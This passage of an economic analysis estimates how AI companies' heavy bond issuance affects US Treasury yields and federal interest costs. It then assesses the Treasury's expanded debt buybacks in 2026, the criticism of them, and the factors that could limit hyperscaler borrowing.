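The CBO's own estimates are close to these. CBO (2024) estimated that if all interest rates were 10 basis points higher than forecast from January 2024, interest on the debt it already expected would rise by $12 billion in fiscal 2025 and $42 billion in 2034. Deficits would grow by $324 billion over ten years, including $47 billion in interest on the extra borrowing.

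The debt has grown since then. *1% Higher Interest Rates Add $3.5 Trillion in Debt* (2026), by the budget watchdog CRFB, uses the CBO's online calculator and puts the ten-year cost of a 10-basis-point rise at $387 billion. The CBO's own *How Changes in Economic Conditions Might Affect the Federal Budget* (2026) puts the cost of the most expensive of its four scenarios at $379 billion. That is probably the scenario with higher interest rates, which was also the most expensive in 2024. A lasting rise of 5 basis points would therefore cost about $190 billion over ten years, less than 1% of the $24.4 trillion of deficits the CBO already expects.

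### Whether the AI part matters

Federal interest costs will pass $1 trillion this year and $2.1 trillion by 2036, according to CRFB. If AI borrowing raises yields by 5 basis points and the rise lasts, it will account for about $20 billion of the 2036 bill, or 1%. That is a significant sum, but too small to change the overall budget outlook.

In February, CBO (2026) forecast that the ten-year yield would average 4.3% in 2027, but in early December it was about 5%. CRFB's figures imply that if all interest rates stayed 0.7 percentage points above the forecast for a decade, federal debt would be about $2.5 trillion higher. The 5 basis points attributed to AI borrowing would account for less than a tenth of that increase.

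AI companies' borrowing would matter to the federal budget if the high estimate for 2031 came true. Five years of borrowing would then raise the ten-year yield by 47 basis points, and the government might be paying roughly $150 billion a year more in interest by 2036, even if bill rates didn't change. For that to happen, the companies would have to keep borrowing $300 billion a year and repay none of it, and each dollar borrowed would have to raise yields by close to the largest amount that earlier research supports.

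AI could also improve the budget. In the CBO's 2024 estimates, productivity growth that is 0.1 percentage points slower each year adds $304 billion to deficits over ten years, almost as much as interest rates that are 0.1 points higher. The CBO says faster growth would reduce deficits by about as much as slower growth increases them. So if AI borrowing raises all rates by 5 basis points, AI has to speed up productivity growth by only about 0.05 points a year to offset the added interest costs, even after accounting for faster growth raising interest rates somewhat. Bessent's hope of a productivity boom within months may be too optimistic, but an extra 0.05 points would be much easier to achieve.

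### Testing the feedback loop

Fortune and Jonathan Hill of Barclays described a loop in which higher yields increase federal debt, which pushes yields up further. The loop is real, but its strength depends on how much the added debt raises yields.

A 5-basis-point rise in Treasury yields would add about $190 billion to the debt after ten years, or 0.4% of a $46 trillion economy. Gimbel and the CBO use a rule that yields rise 2 basis points for each 1% of GDP in added debt, so the extra debt would raise yields by another 0.8 basis points. Even at the Mercatus Center's 5 basis points per 1% of GDP, it would raise them by only 2. The total rise after a decade would therefore be 6 or 7 basis points.

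The second-round effect is proportionally the same for a larger rise in rates. CRFB estimates that rates one percentage point above forecast would raise debt in 2036 from 120% to 128% of GDP. That extra debt would add 16 basis points to yields under the CBO's rule and 40 under Mercatus'. For this second-round increase to match the initial one-point rise within ten years, each additional 1% of GDP in debt would have to add more than 12 basis points.

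In CRFB's scenario, interest costs in 2036 are $2.7 trillion instead of $2.1 trillion, which makes the deficit about 1.3% of GDP larger. Plante and colleagues estimate that yields rise 14 to 17 basis points for each 1% of GDP added to the deficit, so the larger deficit would raise them by about 20 basis points. This estimate doesn't imply a runaway loop either.

These estimates come mostly from years when investors had little doubt about US debt, and they could be far too low in a panic. The loop also continues after 2036. CRFB warns that rising interest costs could eventually lead to a debt spiral. That worry is reasonable when deficits are $2 trillion or $3 trillion a year, but AI bonds add very little to the risk.

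### Mortgages and other private loans

GAO points out that Treasury yields also influence the rates on mortgages, car loans, student loans and business loans. If mortgage rates rise in step with Treasury yields, an extra 5 basis points would add about $13 to the monthly payment on a $400,000, thirty-year mortgage at 6%. The ten-year yield's full rise of 111 basis points between late February and early December would add about $290 a month.

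Most American homeowners have fixed-rate mortgages, so the increase in rates affects people who are buying or moving. A family that would have bought a house at 6% may not buy one at 7%. Savers who buy bonds, however, gain from higher rates. AI's share of the increase is probably small here too.

### How a buyback works

The Treasury has bought back some of its own debt for several years. It buys older issues, which trade less often than new ones, so that investors can sell them more easily. In May, the U.S. Treasury (2026) planned to buy up to $38 billion of these older issues over the following quarter. It also planned to buy up to $25 billion of debt due in less than two years, to manage its cash.

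On 18 August, the Treasury bought back $2 billion of bonds with twenty to thirty years left to maturity. *US Treasury to double sizes of some debt buyback operations* (Psaledakis, Lawder and Burns, 2026) reports that investors offered to sell nearly $20 billion, and that the thirty-year yield still reached 5.34% that day. The next morning, the Treasury announced that from 9 September it would buy back at least $4 billion of long bonds each time instead of $2 billion.

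For example, an old bond with a face value of $1,000 that pays $30 a year and has 25 years left is worth about $685 when yields are 5.3%. A one-basis-point rise in yields lowers its price by about $1.06, compared with 78 cents for the ten-year note in the earlier example. So if the Treasury buys back $1 billion of these bonds by face value, it removes as much interest-rate risk from the market as it would by buying back about $1.36 billion of those ten-year notes.

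The Treasury pays about $685 million for the long bonds. *Treasury buyback fails to shock and awe the bond market* (Phillips, 2026) explains that it can take the money from its bank account or sell short-term debt. If it sells three-month bills, investors swap long bonds with a lot of interest-rate risk for bills with hardly any. *美国财政部宣布扩大国债回购规模，美债收益率应声回落* (财联社, 2026), from a Chinese financial news service, quotes Peter Boockvar of One Point BFG Wealth Partners as saying that this only rearranges the debt's maturities and doesn't pay it off.

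The more the Treasury relies on short-term bills, the sooner a Fed rate rise increases the government's interest costs. In September 2025, a third of federal debt was already due within a year, up from 24% in 2014, according to k4i.

### What the buybacks could achieve

The U.S. Treasury's *Tentative Schedule of Treasury Buyback Operations* (2026) listed seven purchases of long bonds between 10 September and 4 November. The Treasury raised the limit to $6 billion for the 10 September purchase and promised at least $4 billion for each of the others. If it bought $6 billion every time, it would remove $42 billion of bonds from the market by face value, or roughly $50 billion in ten-year equivalents. The old $2 billion limit would have allowed a third of that, so the expansion would remove at most about $35 billion more in ten-year equivalents.

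The expansion of buybacks equals 0.11% of GDP. If yields fall by 3 to 10 basis points for each 1% of GDP, it should have lowered the ten-year yield by about one basis point at most. Yet on 19 August the ten-year yield fell by 6 basis points and the thirty-year by 9, according to *Treasury doubles debt buybacks as Bessent moves to steady bond market* (Cox, 2026).

That reaction was probably mostly to what the change signalled about the Treasury's intentions. The Treasury had published its buyback plans only two weeks earlier, so the change surprised traders. John Briggs of the bank Natixis thought traders could infer from it that the Treasury would try to intervene if yields rose too far, and at roughly what level. Krishna Guha of Evercore ISI thought it could scare off investors who were betting against long bonds, but that it did almost nothing about the need to finance "the tidal wave of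 hyperscaler debt" on top of very large deficits.

Guha is right about the financing, since a buyback doesn't reduce what anyone has to borrow. But buybacks do reduce the amount of interest-rate risk in the market. Four quarters of expanded buybacks at the same pace would remove about $140 billion of ten-year equivalents, or around 40% of what De Vere and colleagues expected AI companies to add in 2026. If AI bonds raise the ten-year yield by 5 basis points, the Treasury could in principle offset about 2 of those basis points this way.

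### Falling yields, then rising ones

By 21 August, long-term yields had climbed back above their level before the announcement, and Bessent was signalling that he might do more, according to Euronews' *Bessent vows bigger buybacks* (2026). Three days later, he confirmed that regular auctions would go ahead as planned, so the Treasury would keep selling new long bonds while it bought old ones (Revell, *Bessent says Treasury auctions will continue as usual despite expanded buyback program*, 2026).

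On 9 September the Treasury announced the $6 billion purchase for the following day, and this time yields rose. The ten-year yield ended the day at 4.84%. A day later it reached 4.93%, according to *Scott Bessent dared the $32 trillion bond market* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026).

A larger buyback can raise yields if investors had expected an even larger one. Ira Jersey of Bloomberg Intelligence thought each buyback would have to be $10 billion or more to make a difference. Steven Zeng of Deutsche Bank said the Treasury had "created this monster that it now has to keep feeding". Disappointment over the $6 billion buyback may explain only part of the rise in yields, because oil prices were also climbing that week. Paul Donovan of the bank UBS thought investors cared mainly about oil prices and that the buybacks had had no discernible effect.

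### Druckenmiller's criticism and Bessent's answer

Stanley Druckenmiller, a well-known investor and a friend and mentor of Bessent, objected to the whole approach in the Wall Street Journal. He argued that governments that defy market fundamentals "always lose". *If the Bloomberg Terminal bros are unhappy with what I'm doing* (Pringle, 2026) reported his view that high yields gave Washington information it needed, and that it should let the bond market set them.

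The criticism is strongest if the deficit is keeping yields high, because a government that hides the price of its borrowing has less reason to borrow less. It is weaker if a burst of AI bond sales has temporarily oversupplied the market for long-term bonds, because the Treasury is then selling fewer of them when investors already have too many. Judging by the numbers above, AI bonds appear to be a small part of the problem, which favours Druckenmiller.

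Bessent answered his critics on 10 September by saying that yields had never been so closely tied to energy prices and that the country would get through this supply shock. He also said that the term premium wasn't significantly elevated, so investors weren't demanding much extra to hold long-term US debt. As further evidence, he said that investors had offered to sell the Treasury fewer long bonds than before, which suggested that they wanted to keep them.

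Bessent's answer is an odd defence of buybacks, because they work mainly by lowering the term premium. If the premium is already low, buybacks can't lower it much, and if yields are high because of oil, buying old bonds won't help. His answer is also hard to reconcile with his earlier remarks about AI companies competing for capital. AI bonds should also push up yields by raising the term premium, so if the premium isn't elevated, they can't have raised yields much.

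The official purpose of the buybacks, to make old bonds easier to trade, avoids this problem because a buyback can do that without changing yields much. But few people in the market seem to have believed this was the only purpose.

### November

On 4 November, the Treasury set out its plans for the next quarter. It kept the $6 billion limit for each purchase of long bonds, according to 财联社's *为削减长债标售铺路？* (2026). It also offered $125 billion of new notes and bonds to replace about $97 billion coming due and raise $28 billion of new cash, according to McMaster's *Quarterly Refunding Statement of Assistant Secretary for Financial Markets Hunter McMaster* (2026). The $125 billion total, unchanged from the previous ten quarters, consisted of $58 billion in three-year notes, $42 billion in ten-year notes and $25 billion in thirty-year bonds.

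Analysts were more interested in the Treasury's decision to drop the words "at least" from its statement that it would keep auction sizes steady for "at least" the next several quarters. Many took this as preparation for selling fewer twenty- and thirty-year bonds and more notes of two to seven years. Citigroup had expected cuts that month. Wells Fargo and TD Securities moved their forecasts of a change from early 2027 to August. JPMorgan's strategists also expected more short-term debt from August, but they expected long bonds to shrink as a share of the debt without a cut.

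Smaller long-bond auctions would be a stronger tool than buybacks. If the Treasury replaced $100 billion of a year's thirty-year bond sales with five-year notes, it would remove roughly $130 billion of ten-year equivalents, more than a third of the AI companies' total. The $100 billion is about a fifth of the Treasury's current annual sales of twenty- and thirty-year debt. But Greenwood, Hanson and Stein found that companies tend to borrow long-term when the government doesn't, so hyperscalers might respond by selling even more thirty-year bonds, which would undo some of the benefit.

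The Treasury Borrowing Advisory Committee, a group of dealers and investors that advises the Treasury, also published its *Report to the Secretary of the Treasury* that week. The report attributed the rise in yields since August partly to "stronger economic activity and associated financing needs", and partly to energy disruptions and the Fed's rate rise. The quoted phrase could cover both AI investment and AI borrowing.

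On 17 November the Treasury tried to buy up to $6 billion of long-term bonds but bought only $1.18 billion. Investors had offered $4.5 billion, compared with at least $10.5 billion at each of the previous seven purchases, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Treasury Buys $1.18 Billion in Long-Term Bonds Against $6 Billion Target* (2026). The weak response gives some support to Bessent's point that holders wanted to keep their bonds. Yields were falling for much of that month, so investors may have had less reason to sell. The shortfall also means that the Treasury can't count on buying the full amount, so the estimate of $140 billion a year is a ceiling.

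### What could limit AI borrowing

The Treasury can adjust the maturity of its own debt, but it can't stop Amazon from selling bonds. MSCI expects lenders to hold back hyperscaler borrowing through the higher spreads they charge and the limits on how much business banks can do with any one company.

Higher spreads are the weaker limit on AI companies' borrowing. If the companies sell $300 billion of bonds in a year and pay 30 basis points more than they used to, they will pay an extra $900 million a year in interest. That is about 0.1% of the $777 billion they plan to spend on capital investment in 2026. A company that expects large profits from AI won't cancel a data centre over that, though it may sell shares or shorter-term bonds instead.

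Limits on how much an investor can lend to a single borrower are harder to get around, because the borrower can't remove them by offering a higher yield. A $50 billion bond fund that can put at most 2% of its money into one company can't buy any more Amazon bonds once it owns $1 billion of them.

Banks have similar limits, and loans are only part of what counts towards them. A bank may have given Oracle a credit line, arranged an interest-rate swap for it, and lent to a developer that depends on Oracle's rent. If these add up to $6 billion and the bank's limit is $5 billion, it can get back within the limit by buying $1 billion of credit default swaps, which work like insurance. The bank pays a yearly premium, and the seller covers its losses if Oracle defaults.

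MSCI found that the cost of this insurance has risen even more than bond spreads for most hyperscalers. If the premium rises from 50 to 100 basis points, the bank in the example pays $10 million a year instead of $5 million, and will try to pass the increase on to its customer. Demand for the insurance has grown enough that Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft joined a widely traded index of credit default swaps in March. A high premium doesn't prove that banks have reached their limit, because premiums also rise when investors worry about default. MSCI says only that banks "may be approaching" it.

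Borrowing in other currencies gives companies access to investors who don't yet own much of their debt, but those markets are smaller and reach their limits sooner. A bank's limit on its exposure to Alphabet normally covers the whole company, so borrowing in sterling instead of dollars doesn't let the bank lend it more.

### The autumn slowdown

By November, construction problems were also limiting borrowing. In the note reported by 金融界, PIMCO's Lotfi Karoui wrote that permit restrictions and higher costs were delaying data-centre projects and the bond sales that would have paid for them. He wrote that the extra yield on data-centre bonds over their tenants' own bonds fell from close to 180 basis points to about 146 as these sales were delayed.

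A smaller supply of bonds would explain this, but so would calmer markets after the autumn's losses. PIMCO also isn't neutral, since it invests in bonds and the same note recommended these data-centre bonds over the technology companies' own bonds.

Forecasts of spending were still rising. Analysts expected the five hyperscalers to spend more than $1.2 trillion a year on capital investment over the next two years, up from the earlier forecast of $1.08 trillion for 2027. PIMCO thought the companies would cut or postpone some of this spending. The Democrats' big win in the midterm elections had also revived doubts about whether such large investments would pay off.

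Delaying even a small share of their investment could reduce the companies' borrowing substantially, because they pay for most of it from their own cash flow and borrow much of the rest. The earlier forecasts of $1.08 trillion of spending and a $200 billion cash shortfall in 2027 imply cash flow of about $880 billion before investment. If spending rises to $1.2 trillion and cash flow doesn't change, the shortfall grows to $320 billion. Postponing a tenth of the spending would then cut the shortfall by more than a third, back to $200 billion. Based on estimates from bond-supply research, $120 billion less borrowing would lower the ten-year Treasury yield by 1 to 4 basis points.

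The effect would be smaller if the companies built the same data centres later, because investors look ahead and bonds they expect to be issued in 2029 still have some influence on yields today. Karoui expects something closer to this, with a build-out that is slower and less smooth but not much smaller.

Delays don't reduce every company's need for money. Karoui is more worried about heavily indebted companies that build data centres for others. If a project opens a year late, the rent also arrives a year late, but the builder still owes interest and payments for the chips it has ordered. Some of these companies may therefore have to borrow more.
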